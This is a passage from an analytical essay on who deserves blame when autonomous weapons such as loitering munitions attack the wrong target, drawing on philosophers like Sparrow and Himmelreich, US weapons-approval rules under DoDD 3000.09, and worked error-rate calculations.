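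The programmers would deserve blame if they had been negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle anyway takes over the responsibility. A weapon that learns from experience can also make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

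An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and remains responsible if they do. Sparrow allows that the same may be true of a commander who uses an autonomous weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it. The more autonomous the weapon, the greater the danger of blaming officers for decisions they did not control.

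Blaming the machine would make sense only if people could punish it, and Sparrow argues that only something that can suffer can be punished. The suffering would have to be real enough that people would feel they had wronged the machine if it later proved innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, and its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to war. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to fall between tools and persons for the foreseeable future, as child soldiers do. A child with a rifle makes decisions that the officer in charge does not fully control, but doesn't understand them well enough to deserve punishment.

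The sixth step rests mainly on respect for the dead. Sparrow thinks an army treats its enemies like vermin if nobody takes responsibility for killing them, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. A second, practical reason is that prosecuting war crimes requires identifying the people responsible. Sparrow accepts that accidents in war sometimes leave nobody to blame, and objects only to weapons that typically have this result.

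The third step is the weakest in the truck case, because it depends on what choosing a target involves. Sparrow's aircraft has reasons for the massacre. The loitering munitions compare sensor readings with what air-defence vehicles look like, and they choose a target only in the sense that no person picks it. By Sparrow's reasoning, an attack on the truck is more like a stray shell than like the massacre, so it can be fair to blame the commander. A weapon controlled by a more general AI, which could form and revise plans, would be a harder case.

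### Control over a risk

Oimann (2023) sorts the debate by whether people think responsibility gaps exist, are a new moral problem, and can be solved. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, denies that lack of control creates a gap.

Under Himmelreich's demanding definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur in any of them without that order. A commander who tells a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound therefore controls the bombing. If the order is to patrol a region and attack any legitimate targets, the commander doesn't control the bombing of any particular target, because in slightly different circumstances the weapon would have attacked something else or nothing. But the commander does control whether the weapon is there, and therefore the range of things that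 might happen, which Himmelreich calls a "probabilistic outcome".

Three claims then conflict:

- The commander does not control the particular bombing.
- Responsibility requires control.
- The commander is responsible for the particular bombing.

Some philosophers reject the first claim by using a weaker notion of control. Others reject the second, for instance because they think people can be responsible for results that depend on luck. Himmelreich rejects the third and argues that the commander is responsible for taking the risk. A killer who switches on a machine that kills one of two captives at random cannot control which one dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

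This seems right about control, but the standard is easy to meet. Anyone who is free to launch a weapon or keep it on the ground controls the probabilistic outcome, so lack of control will hardly ever excuse a commander. The hard question is then what the commander could foresee, which Himmelreich discusses only briefly. Everybody knows that people and machines sometimes mistake their targets, and armed forces test new weapons and tell commanders how often they malfunction.

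A commander can know that a mistake is possible without knowing how likely it is. Suppose tests show that the munitions mistake one farm truck in 200 for a missile launcher, and the commander expects four trucks to cross the area during the six hours. If each truck is at risk once and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 1 − 0.995<sup>4</sup>, or about 2 per cent. If a hidden fault has raised the error rate to one in five, the chance is 1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 59 per cent. The commander foresaw that a truck might be hit, but accepted a risk about thirty times smaller than the real one. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable an event can be and still be part of the outcome that the commander controls.

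Himmelreich also uses "responsible" in a wider sense than "deserving blame". In another example, a mountain-rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. The commander owes an explanation, and perhaps an apology, but deserves blame only if the decision was negligent or reckless. Owing an explanation is a form of accountability, so Himmelreich's argument gives a moral reason to make commanders answer for the risks they take, but it doesn't show that they are to blame when something goes wrong.

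### Is the weapon more than a tool?

The philosopher Michael Robillard thinks the gap argument depends on treating the weapon as partly a moral agent. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), he argues that the weapon either is a moral agent or isn't. If it is, it deserves blame in proportion to its autonomy, and it may also have rights, so sending it to war could wrong it. If it isn't, the people behind it deserve blame to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to and could have acted differently. If none of them could have known, the harm was an accident, like any other equipment failure. Robillard based this argument on the journal article *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), which rejects as incoherent the idea of a weapon that makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them.

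Child soldiers show that this choice is too simple, because an eight-year-old clearly makes decisions but doesn't deserve an adult's share of blame for them. Still, the example doesn't help Sparrow much. An officer who arms an eight-year-old and sends the child into a village deserves severe blame for what follows, even though the child picks the victims, because the officer should never have sent the child.

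Robillard's treatment of accidents is more persuasive, and Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap supports it. By that definition, a gap exists only if a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. As with the honest mistakes in Heller's argument, nobody would blame a careful lookout who mistook the truck for a launcher at dusk, so there is no gap if a munition makes the same mistake. The case is less clear if the munition attacks a bright red tractor that no careful soldier would confuse with a launcher. Robillard could reply that a broken fin can send an ordinary missile into a school, which no decent soldier would attack, and that people don't regard this as a new kind of moral problem. That reply seems sufficient for weapons as simple as these munitions.

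Robillard also warns that talk of responsibility gaps gives designers and officers an excuse not to examine their own conduct. If they believe the machine acted by itself, they have less reason to find out what they could have done differently.

In *The Soldier's Share*, the philosopher Kevin Schieman also treats the weapon as a tool. When a soldier wrongly kills a civilian, part of the blame usually falls on the soldier, and Sparrow worries that nobody bears this part if a machine does the killing. Schieman argues that the people who delegate the task to the machine bear it. Even human soldiers act for a political community rather than purely for their own ends, and their commanders must ensure that they are fit to use force and do so within the rules.

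Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl and shot her parents and six-year-old sister. Before the murders, Green told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and the battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and wrote on a medical form that this was his only interest. His unit kept him on duty. Schieman suggests that Green's superiors would have been negligent even if he had never killed the family.

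The example shows that commanders can deserve blame for relying on someone, or something, unfit to use force. But Green's superiors had repeated warnings, so the case doesn't show whether a commander deserves blame when there was no warning. Schieman considers the complaint that it would be unfair to blame a commander for an autonomous weapon's choices, and answers "so much the worse for fairness". That may be a good rule for deciding who must answer for a failure, but it does not make someone deserve blame for a danger that no careful person could have discovered.

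Schieman is more convincing about precautions. The US Navy's Captor, an underwater mine that entered service in the late 1970s, released a torpedo when it detected what sounded like a Soviet submarine. It could not judge whether sinking the submarine was justified, and like every such system it made some errors. Its commanders therefore had to decide where and when to lay it, and keep the danger to civilian ships low. They could deserve blame for doing this badly even if they did not know which ship the mine would attack.

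### Sharing the blame

A commenter on Robillard's post objected that so many people may contribute to an attack that nobody can work out who deserves blame. Miller (2025) tries to address this with joint responsibility, in which each person is responsible for their own contribution and, together with the others, for the result. The group isn't a separate person who takes the blame for its members. When a drone crew kills a man laying a roadside bomb, for example, the analyst who identifies him, the commander who gives the order and the operator who fires are all morally responsible for his death.

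Miller argues that leaders are responsible for unjust harm if they deployed an autonomous weapon that they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller adds a precautionary principle, under which poor understanding of a dangerous technology is itself a reason for restraint. If military leaders ignore this principle and the weapon destroys a civilian vehicle by mistake, they are normally responsible, even if nobody could have intervened in time.

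Joint responsibility is most useful when each person knew part of the truth. Suppose a tester noticed two odd readings, an engineer knew that few farm vehicles appeared in the training images, and the commander knew that the harvest had begun. None of them could have predicted the attack alone, but each may have known enough to raise a question. If they all kept quiet, it seems fair to blame each of them a little.

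If ten people did their jobs carefully and had no sign of a fault, none of them deserves blame, and holding them jointly responsible doesn't change that. Their shared aim doesn't make them culpable either, because they were all trying to destroy missile launchers. Any blame for the truck has to come from what they knew or should have known.

The precautionary principle also needs limits, because without them it would rule out every first use of a new weapon. Miller would prohibit weapons that nobody can override, but considers some unpredictable weapons acceptable under restrictive conditions. Such a weapon is more acceptable if it has a small warhead and a short range, does not learn during the mission, and operates where there are no civilians.

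### Blame for the launch and blame for the death

These replies all trace the blame to decisions people made before the attack. Wood's *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that some human will almost always be obviously responsible for deploying the weapon and for everything that follows from that decision. Responsibility for the deployment is hard to deny, but extending it to everything that follows is too broad if "responsible" means "blameworthy".

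A commander is to blame for a death only if launching the munitions was wrong given what the commander knew or should have known, and the death resulted from the danger that made it wrong. Suppose a commander recklessly launches the munitions over roads full of farm trucks, and one munition's battery fails for an unrelated reason, so that it falls on a shepherd in an empty field. The commander deserves blame for the launch but hardly for the shepherd's death, because the launch was reckless due to the trucks, and the battery could have failed on a careful mission too.

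Luck complicates this. If two commanders take the same reckless risk and only one hits a truck, their decisions are equally bad. Himmelreich's view implies that they are responsible for the same thing, but many people would put more blame on the one who killed somebody. Either way, the commander who hit nothing also did wrong, even if this never comes to light in an inquiry.

Blaming the officer for the launch might satisfy Sparrow. The driver's family could learn who sent the munitions, how much danger to trucks that officer had accepted, and why the launchers seemed worth that danger. They could not learn why anyone had chosen this truck, because nobody had. The same is true for the relatives of someone killed by a stray shell, and Sparrow doesn't consider artillery unethical for that reason.

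### When not knowing is no excuse

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* describes how the interval between authorisation and attack lets a commander deny knowing what the system did. Such a denial is easier to make when the launch comes hours before the attack, but it excuses the commander from moral blame only if they could not reasonably have known about the danger at launch.

A doctor who prescribes penicillin without asking about allergies cannot use ignorance as an excuse if the patient has an allergic reaction. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance. One explanation, for which Himmelreich cites a 1983 article by Holly Smith among other works, traces the blame to a "benighting action", an earlier act or omission that left the person ignorant. The doctor couldn't control the allergic reaction, but could have asked about allergies beforehand.

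A commander is at fault for not asking about a weapon only if they had some reason to ask and an opportunity to do so. Sending armed munitions over inhabited land is usually reason enough, since the standard of care rises with the stakes and, as Himmelreich notes, with the duties of a person's role. An officer with a week to plan can read test reports, but one whose position is about to fall may have only ten minutes. Commanders can reasonably rely on official approval of the weapon to answer some of their questions, though not necessarily all.

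It is also unreasonable to hold a commander responsible for a death if the information they failed to check would not have prevented it. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills the driver of a farm truck, and the commander never opened the weapon's manual. If the manual did not mention farm trucks, reading it would not have saved the driver. The commander deserves some blame for carelessness, but not for the death.

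Even a well-informed commander can deserve blame for launching a weapon for a bad reason. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, argues that people who delegate a task to an autonomous system are to blame for unforeseen harm if they were negligent or if their purpose did not justify the risk. In one of Porter's scenarios, a missile that uses machine learning destroys a terrorist munitions factory without killing anyone on the ground, but the debris contaminates a village's only drinking water source. Careful planners may not have foreseen that harm, but they still had to decide whether destroying the factory was worth the risk of using the missile. By the same reasoning, a commander who launched the loitering munitions mainly to use them up before they expired would deserve blame even if every safety check had gone well.

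### Four versions of the truck case

In each version below, the commander freely launches the munitions over farmland to destroy air-defence vehicles and expects about four farm trucks to cross the area. One munition mistakes a truck for a launcher and kills the driver.

| Version | What the commander knew or could have learned | Is blame for the launch reasonable? | Is blame for the driver's death reasonable? |
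|---|---|---|---|
| Known defect | A warning stated that the munitions mistake one farm truck in five for a launcher | Yes, unless an exceptional need justified the risk | Yes, if the launch was unjustified |
| Use inside tested conditions | Tests on similar farmland found an error rate of one in 200 | No, if the target was worth the risk and the commander took proper precautions | No, on the same conditions |
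| Use outside tested conditions | The manual stated that the tests took place only in desert | Usually, unless an urgent need justified the risk | Yes, if the launch was unjustified and the change of surroundings caused the mistake |
| Hidden defect | Tests found an error rate of one in 200, and nothing available to the commander revealed that a fault had raised it to one in five | No, if the launch was otherwise justified | No, though someone else may deserve blame |

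With the known defect, the weapon has about a 59 per cent chance of attacking at least one truck, so the commander should expect it to hit a civilian vehicle. A commander who read the warning and ignored it is more to blame than one who never read it, but the second commander has no good excuse either, because the warning would have been easy to check and should have led them to cancel the launch.

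Under the tested conditions, the chance is about 2 per cent. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the launchers threatened and whether the commander could have reduced the risk, perhaps by waiting until nightfall, when fewer trucks would be on the roads. A commander who did everything reasonable still owes the family an explanation, just as an artillery officer would.

Nobody knows the error rate outside the tested conditions. It might be one in 200 or one in five, and the commander is at fault for risking other people's lives without knowing how likely a mistake is. Filler takes a stricter view in the DKI APCSS chapter on machine-age warfare, arguing that nobody can ethically use a system without reliably understanding it in the setting concerned, and that the chain of command remains culpable for authorising it. This puts some of the blame on the officers above the commander. But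 no battlefield exactly matches a test range, so commanders have to judge which differences matter. Crops and mud clearly matter if they change how a truck looks to a sensor. If the munition struck because of a fault that would have caused the same mistake in the desert, the commander still deserves blame for the launch, but it is much less clear that they deserve blame for the death.

In the case of the hidden defect, the commander accepted a 2 per cent risk but unknowingly imposed a 59 per cent risk. If people at the manufacturer knew about the fault and concealed it, they deserve the blame. If nobody could reasonably have found it, the death was an accident, though the commander must still answer for it to superiors. An officer might agree in advance to take the blame for such accidents, but the agreement probably would not make the blame deserved. The defect excuses the commander only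 once, because after the first mistaken attack the commander has reason to suspect a fault.

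## How can official approval separate accountability from responsibility?

Official approval can make it harder to blame a commander for a weapon's failure while making it easier to hold the commander accountable. A commander whose munitions have a hidden defect deserves no blame for it, partly because other officials tested and approved the weapon, which gave the commander good reason to trust it. Those approvals also lead to a launch order with the commander's name on it, so if a munition destroys a civilian truck, it is clear who has to answer for it.

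### From requirement to launch order

If the loitering munitions are American, the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets out most of the steps required before a unit can use them.

Official approval begins with a requirement, a description of what the force needs. Combatant commanders report their needs through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, who assesses the requirement and its main performance figures. Accepting a requirement for a small drone that can find air-defence vehicles by itself means agreeing that the force needs one, before anyone has shown that it would work. A gap in the requirement can carry over into testing. If it includes a figure for air-defence vehicles found but none for farm trucks spared, the testers have no agreed standard for mistakes.

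The service developing the munitions then tests them, under standards that two Pentagon offices oversee. The tests should give "sufficient confidence" that the munitions work as expected against an enemy who is trying to fool them, and that they keep to the time and area their commander intended. If the munitions fly past 200 farm trucks without attacking any, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, and that holds only for trucks and terrain like those in the trials. Testers also look for unintended engagements. The 2012 directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), defined these partly by the "commander's intent", and testers can only guess what a future commander will intend.

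Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but its own rules require a legal review of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that it intends to buy or modify. The lawyers who carry out these reviews can conclude that a weapon is capable of lawful use, but not that a particular attack will be lawful, because that depends on how many civilians are in the area and how important the target is militarily.

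Autonomous weapons usually also need a senior review, which has two stages. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve the weapon. Before it reaches units, it needs a second approval, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. These approvals cover certain missions, targets, operating environments and expected enemy countermeasures. A later version must go through both stages again if changes in any of these, or in its algorithms, put it outside the original approval.

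Many weapons are exempt from the senior review. The munitions would be exempt if they could attack only targets that an operator had picked. Certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles are also exempt. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a provision in the U.S. defence act for fiscal 2026, requires the Secretary of Defense to tell Congress about waivers.

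There is little public evidence of how the senior review works in practice. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through it, according to the law and policy site Lawfare. By July 2026, Just Security had found no reports that the United States had authorised an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it had also found no direct statement from the department that it wasn't using one.

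Once a unit has the munitions, rules of engagement determine when it may use force and against what. They might permit attacks on air-defence vehicles in a certain region, but they don't establish that a munition can recognise one. The launch order then specifies the area, the hours and the type of target. Under the directive, combatant commanders must use each weapon in keeping with its testing and approval, and anyone who authorises or directs its use must take appropriate care. The last people in the chain therefore have to work out whether the day's farmland, traffic and weather are within the conditions that earlier offices approved.

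### The pending revision

These rules may soon change. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department kept the core of the 2012 policy when it reissued the directive in January 2023. No revision followed in 2025. On 5 June 2026, the White House ordered an update by 3 September and a review every year after that. No new version seems to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

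A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, warning that a hurried update could weaken the safeguards. The White House wants to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and Gallego asked what the department would do about friendly fire and civilian harm if it shortened testing. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, a November memo is also meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding defences against drones.

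Faster approval is not necessarily worse, since some delays add no information about the weapon. But if the department cuts the number of trials and keeps the same approval form, a commander would have the same apparent reason to trust the weapon, with less evidence to justify that trust.

### Approval as a reason to trust the weapon

A battalion commander can't rerun a weapon's tests and has to rely on the people who ran them, much as pilots rely on mechanics and engineers. A commander who reasonably trusted the weapon could not have foreseen its failure, which weakens the case for blaming them.

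The more faulty designs reviewers catch, the more their approval should reassure people. Suppose one in five proposed weapons has a serious fault. If the reviewers catch 90 per cent of the faulty designs and pass all the sound ones, about 2.4 per cent of the approved designs are faulty. If they catch only half, about 11 per cent are, but a commander sees the same approval.

Some American oversight appears weaker in practice than on paper. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, described an October report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. The Pentagon office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan, which AI in autonomous weapons is supposed to follow, were incomplete. The working council on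 responsible AI had not met between late 2024 and August 2025. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reported that officials also acknowledged that weapons and other projects with AI don't always follow the department's guidelines closely.

These facts make it harder for outsiders to judge how far to trust an approval. They do not show that a defective weapon has passed review, because the understaffed office does not approve weapons.

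A commander who couldn't have known about such problems can still reasonably trust the approval, so a poor review that looks careful excuses the commander as much as a careful one does. If the reviewers were careless, they deserve some of the blame. If they did their best with three people doing the work of ten, the fault may lie with whoever left the posts empty, but that decision is very hard to connect to a driver's death.

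Approval cannot excuse a commander who ignores a reason for doubt, such as an earlier mistaken attack, but it may discourage people from looking for such reasons. The 2023 directive came with a flowchart and a working group to guide weapons through the review process, and experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that this had turned a vague review into a clear procedure. That is an improvement, but an officer could easily take a completed flowchart as proof that someone had considered the risk to farm trucks.

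### Who approves the whole risk?

Each office approves the weapon for its own purposes. Suppose five offices each check one part of it: the sensor, the target-recognition software, the navigation, the radio link or the fuse. Each office works carefully but leaves a 2 per cent chance of an undetected fault in its part. If the faults are independent, the chance that all five parts are sound is 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or 90.4 per cent, and the chance of at least one fault is about 9.6 per cent.

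The assumption that the faults are independent matters less here than the assumption that each office checks a different part. The total would be 2 per cent if the faults always occurred together and 10 per cent if they never did. If all five offices instead checked the same part for the same fault, the fault would have to get past every one of them, so each extra check would make the weapon safer. Real approval chains probably include some of both kinds of checking.

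The 2 per cent figure can greatly understate the effect on the truck driver. This example uses the error rates from the hidden-defect case, in which sound munitions mistake one farm truck in 200 for a launcher and faulty ones mistake one in five. Four trucks cross the area, and one fault raises the error rate as much as several do. The table shows how the estimated risk grows as the estimate includes more of the possible faults.

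| Faults taken into account | Chance that the munitions are faulty | Chance that they attack at least one truck |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in the test report | 0% | 2.0% |
| Only the part that one office checked | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| All five parts | 9.6% | 7.5% |

Each office could reasonably decide that 3.1 per cent was acceptable. But the commander who launches the munitions imposes a risk of 7.5 per cent, compared with 2 per cent in the test report. Anyone could calculate the total risk if the offices reported their doubts, but if they pass on only the word "approved", the commander takes on that risk without being able to tell how large it is.

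When so many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to find anyone to blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Miller's concept of joint responsibility does not solve it here, because nobody in the five offices was careless or kept quiet.

Whoever designed the process is another candidate for blame. That person could have foreseen that five separate doubts add up and told somebody to add them. If they had no good reason for not doing so, it seems fair to blame them for the omission, and also for the driver's death if the total would have kept the munitions on the ground. The three officials in the senior review come closest to having the job of adding up the doubts, since they consider the weapon as a whole. But they approve it for a kind of environment, perhaps "open agricultural land", before anyone knows which fields it will fly over or in which season.

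A review can also leave out part of the weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or munition, although the software that directs many of them may increasingly select the targets. If such software told the loitering munitions which vehicles to attack, five excellent checks of the munitions would not test how well the software chose. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software too.

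The chain may become shorter because the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants initially operational by October 2027. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials plan to discuss acquisition powers and "service-like authorities" for the command with Congress. If one command wrote the requirement, bought the weapon and taught units how to use it, it would be easier to find someone who knew the whole risk, but that person might have fewer independent colleagues to raise objections.

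### A name without the power to refuse

After an autonomous weapon attacks a truck, investigators can look for a signature at every stage of the approval process and demand an explanation from whoever signed. Requiring more signatures gives investigators more people to hold accountable, but it doesn't give anyone more control over the munitions.

The officer named on the launch order is usually the easiest person to identify, and under command accountability must answer whether or not they were at fault. It is less clear what the officer could have done differently. In the original truck case, headquarters authorised the launch, so the commander could have decided against it. If headquarters instead orders the launch, the commander normally has to obey as long as the order is lawful, and a vague worry about farm trucks does not make it unlawful. Headquarters has already fixed the area and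 the hours, and the munitions are out of radio contact once in the air. The commander has seen only a two-page summary of the test results.

This commander could not refuse, limit or stop the launch. They could still have objected or asked for a delay until nightfall, and might deserve some blame if they noticed a problem and stayed silent. But they had much less control than the officials who approved the munitions and the headquarters that ordered the launch. Their signature mainly recorded who carried out the order, and it gave them no additional control.

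Official standards don't rule out separating accountability from responsibility. According to Just Security, the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition, and in 2016 US diplomats described it as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. NATO's principles, as The Cove quotes them, require that "clear human responsibility shall apply". An armed force could claim to meet that standard by naming an officer, no matter how little the officer knew.

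The White House's June 2026 memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators, according to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The advantage is that the chain of command has the test reports and can compel officers to explain them. But the armed force would again be investigating itself, and because blaming one launch is easier than reopening the approval of several thousand munitions, investigators would be tempted to blame the commander and look no further.

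### The "Accountability Horizon" theorem

The problems so far come from how people divide work and information, which they could in principle do better. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) goes further, presenting a theorem according to which no fair division of accountability is possible once machines in certain groups become autonomous enough. Accountability in the paper depends on causing and foreseeing a result, so it is closer to fair blame than to a duty to answer.

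They imagine dividing responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, which can go to people or machines, and they set four conditions:

- Only those whose actions affected the outcome can have a share.
- Nobody's share can be larger than the probability they could have given the outcome, based on what they did and knew.
- At least one share must reach some minimum size.
- The shares must add up to 1.

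In the model, each machine follows human guidance some of the time and its own policy otherwise. Its autonomy is the product of two fractions, which measure how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. A machine that scores 0.9 and 0.8 has an autonomy of 0.72. The theorem applies only if influence runs in a loop from people to machines and back, and if the loop settles into a single stable pattern. It also assumes that people can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if their actions affect it.

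The proof starts with outcomes that arise only from the loop. Under the first condition, only the loop's members can have a share in these. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, where Λ is the autonomy of the least autonomous machine in the loop. Under the second condition, no member's share can exceed 1 − Λ either. If the loop has *n* members, their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). This is less than 1 whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, so the fourth condition fails.

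For one operator and one machine, the threshold is 0.5. If the machine's autonomy is 0.72, each can have at most 0.28 of the responsibility, and the remaining 0.44 belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 groups, and the results matched the theorem. But the simulation was built on the same assumptions, so it can't show that real institutions behave this way.

A weapons approval chain mostly doesn't meet the assumptions, because influence runs in one direction. The people who write the requirement influence the testers, the testers influence the senior officials, and so on down to the commander and the munitions. Tibebu and Shemtaga call such structures "always governable". Field reports do go back to the testers, since the directive requires monitoring for changes that call for new tests. But these reports affect later missions, and in the model the group is fixed while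 the outcome develops.

A real loop would exist if an operator watched the munitions by video and corrected them, and the munitions adapted to the corrections. So the theorem could apply to closely supervised munitions but not to ones that fly unsupervised, which seem like the harder case for responsibility.

The second condition also looks too strict. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1 per cent chance of killing someone on a trip, and does. Under this condition, the driver could have at most 1 per cent of the responsibility, and the shares could not add up to 100 per cent, even though no machine made any decision. Most people would say the driver deserves blame because the risk, though small, was unjustified. The fourth condition is doubtful because it leaves no room for accidents that are nobody's fault. Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that requiring only part of the responsibility to be allocated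 raises the threshold without removing it.

Their limit on foresight is also questionable. An operator who knows that a machine attacks trucks on nine flights out of ten can predict the next attack quite well without understanding how the machine works. And if three more people joined the loop with the 0.72 machine, the maximum total would rise from 0.56 to 1.4, which would eliminate the shortfall even if none of them understood the machine any better. But the problem of many hands usually gets worse as more people take part.

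For weapons approvals, then, the theorem adds little to the simpler point that people can act carefully and still leave a risk that nobody fully sees. Better communication between them could reduce that problem.

### How careful review supports a responsible commander

A defender of the approval process could say that it makes commanders more responsible, because a commander without test results would have little to base a judgment on. The error rate of one in 200, the warning about farm trucks and the note that all trials took place in desert would come from official testing. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a similar point to Oliverio, arguing that effective testing helps operators understand a system's strengths and limitations.

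The directive also requires controls that trained operators can easily understand, that show the weapon's status and that include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The munitions must break off any attack they cannot complete within the intended time and area, or get further input from the operator. Gallego worries that a hurried revision could weaken protections like these. A commander who has them has much more control than one who straps explosives to an untested drone, and fewer excuses if something goes wrong.

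Specialisation also helps, because a single officer who had to check the sensor, the software, the law and the fuse would check most of them badly. Five specialists may leave a total risk of 9.6 per cent, compared with the 30 per cent that one overworked officer could easily leave.

These are good reasons to have a review, and they don't conflict with the earlier worries. If the specialists pass on what they learned and the commander has the authority to act on it, approval makes the commander safer to trust with a weapon and more responsible for how they use it. A commander who receives only a verdict may still get a safer weapon because of the review, but will know little more about its dangers than before.

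Suppose two commanders receive the same approved munitions. One gets a certificate and an order to launch by noon. The other gets the certificate, the error rates, a list of the terrain used in the trials and permission to postpone. If both launch over farmland, which the trials did not cover, and each kills a driver, both must answer to their superiors, but blaming the second is much easier to justify.

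## How widely can a weapon act before its commander stops being responsible?

A commander can learn from test reports how often the munitions make mistakes, but the number of mistakes on a given day also depends on how much the launch order leaves to the munitions. The scope of autonomous action is the area, time, target types, number of attacks and conditions within which a weapon may act without a further human decision. In the original truck case, the scope was 100 square kilometres, six hours and any air-defence vehicle.

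A wider scope usually weakens a commander's control or foresight, although each part of the scope does so differently. But very wide permission can make a death easier to foresee.

### What the launch order leaves open

A larger area contains more civilian vehicles that the munitions could mistake for launchers. It is also harder to check in advance, because scouts can watch one crossroads for an hour but not every farm track in 100 square kilometres.

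A longer mission leads to more mistakes in the same way, because new traffic keeps arriving. The commander's information also goes out of date. A road that was empty at noon may be full of refugees by four o'clock, and a launcher's crew may have surrendered.

Target types matter because some military objects have more civilian lookalikes than others. Few civilian objects emit the signals of an air-defence radar. Trucks are harder to identify as lawful targets, since their status depends on who is using them and for what. People are harder still, because the law forbids attacks on soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds keep them from fighting, and a camera may not reveal either fact.

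A limit on the number of attacks limits how many can go wrong because of something the commander didn't know. Three munitions that explode on impact can make at most three wrong attacks, even if the test reports were false and the munitions attack every vehicle they meet.

The surroundings affect how many civilians the munitions encounter and how often the munitions misidentify them. Using the munitions across a hundred square kilometres of sea that ships avoid may be safer for civilians than using them on a single street.

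It also matters whether anyone can watch the munitions and call them back. If someone can, a bad decision at noon need not affect the next six hours. Otherwise, the commander has to decide everything before launch.

### How the mistakes add up

These factors multiply. The expected number of wrong attacks, meaning the average over many similar missions, is roughly:

civilian vehicles per square kilometre × area × encounters per vehicle × error rate

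Suppose the farmland is busier than in the earlier examples, with 20 civilian vehicles per square kilometre. The munitions encounter each vehicle once, mistake one in 1,000 for a launcher, and are numerous enough not to run out. Over 2 square kilometres they encounter 40 civilian vehicles, so the expected number of wrong attacks is 0.04. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999<sup>40</sup>, or about 4 per cent. Over 100 square kilometres, equally accurate munitions encounter 2,000 vehicles. The expected number of wrong attacks is then 2, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999<sup>2000</sup>, or about 86 per cent.

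A real commander won't know the error rate exactly. The table shows what happens if the rate could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

| True error rate | Expected wrong attacks over 2 km² | Chance of at least one | Expected wrong attacks over 100 km² | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.4% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.04 | 4% | 2 | 86% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.4 | 33% | 20 | Almost 100% |

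The best and worst rates differ by a factor of 100 in both areas, but the uncertainty matters much more in the larger one. Across 2 square kilometres, the munitions will probably make no wrong attacks even at the worst rate. Across 100 square kilometres, the commander cannot tell whether to expect none or about 20.

Testing can narrow the range of possible error rates, but only slowly. Testers would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000. The 200 error-free encounters in the earlier example are consistent with a rate as high as 1.5 per cent, which would mean an average of 0.6 wrong attacks in the small area and 30 in the large one.

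The percentages, unlike the averages, are correct only if errors are independent. If one unusual model of truck causes all the errors, they will come in clusters. For example, nine missions in ten might go without error while the tenth destroys 20 trucks. The average is still two per mission, but a commander would more likely than not see no errors in five missions and might conclude that the munitions were safe.

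Accuracy figures are also misleading when civilians greatly outnumber targets. If the 100 square kilometres contain five launchers and the munitions find them all, they will also meet 2,000 civilian vehicles. If they misidentify 0.1 per cent of those vehicles, they will attack two of them, so nearly 30 per cent of their roughly seven attacks will be wrong.

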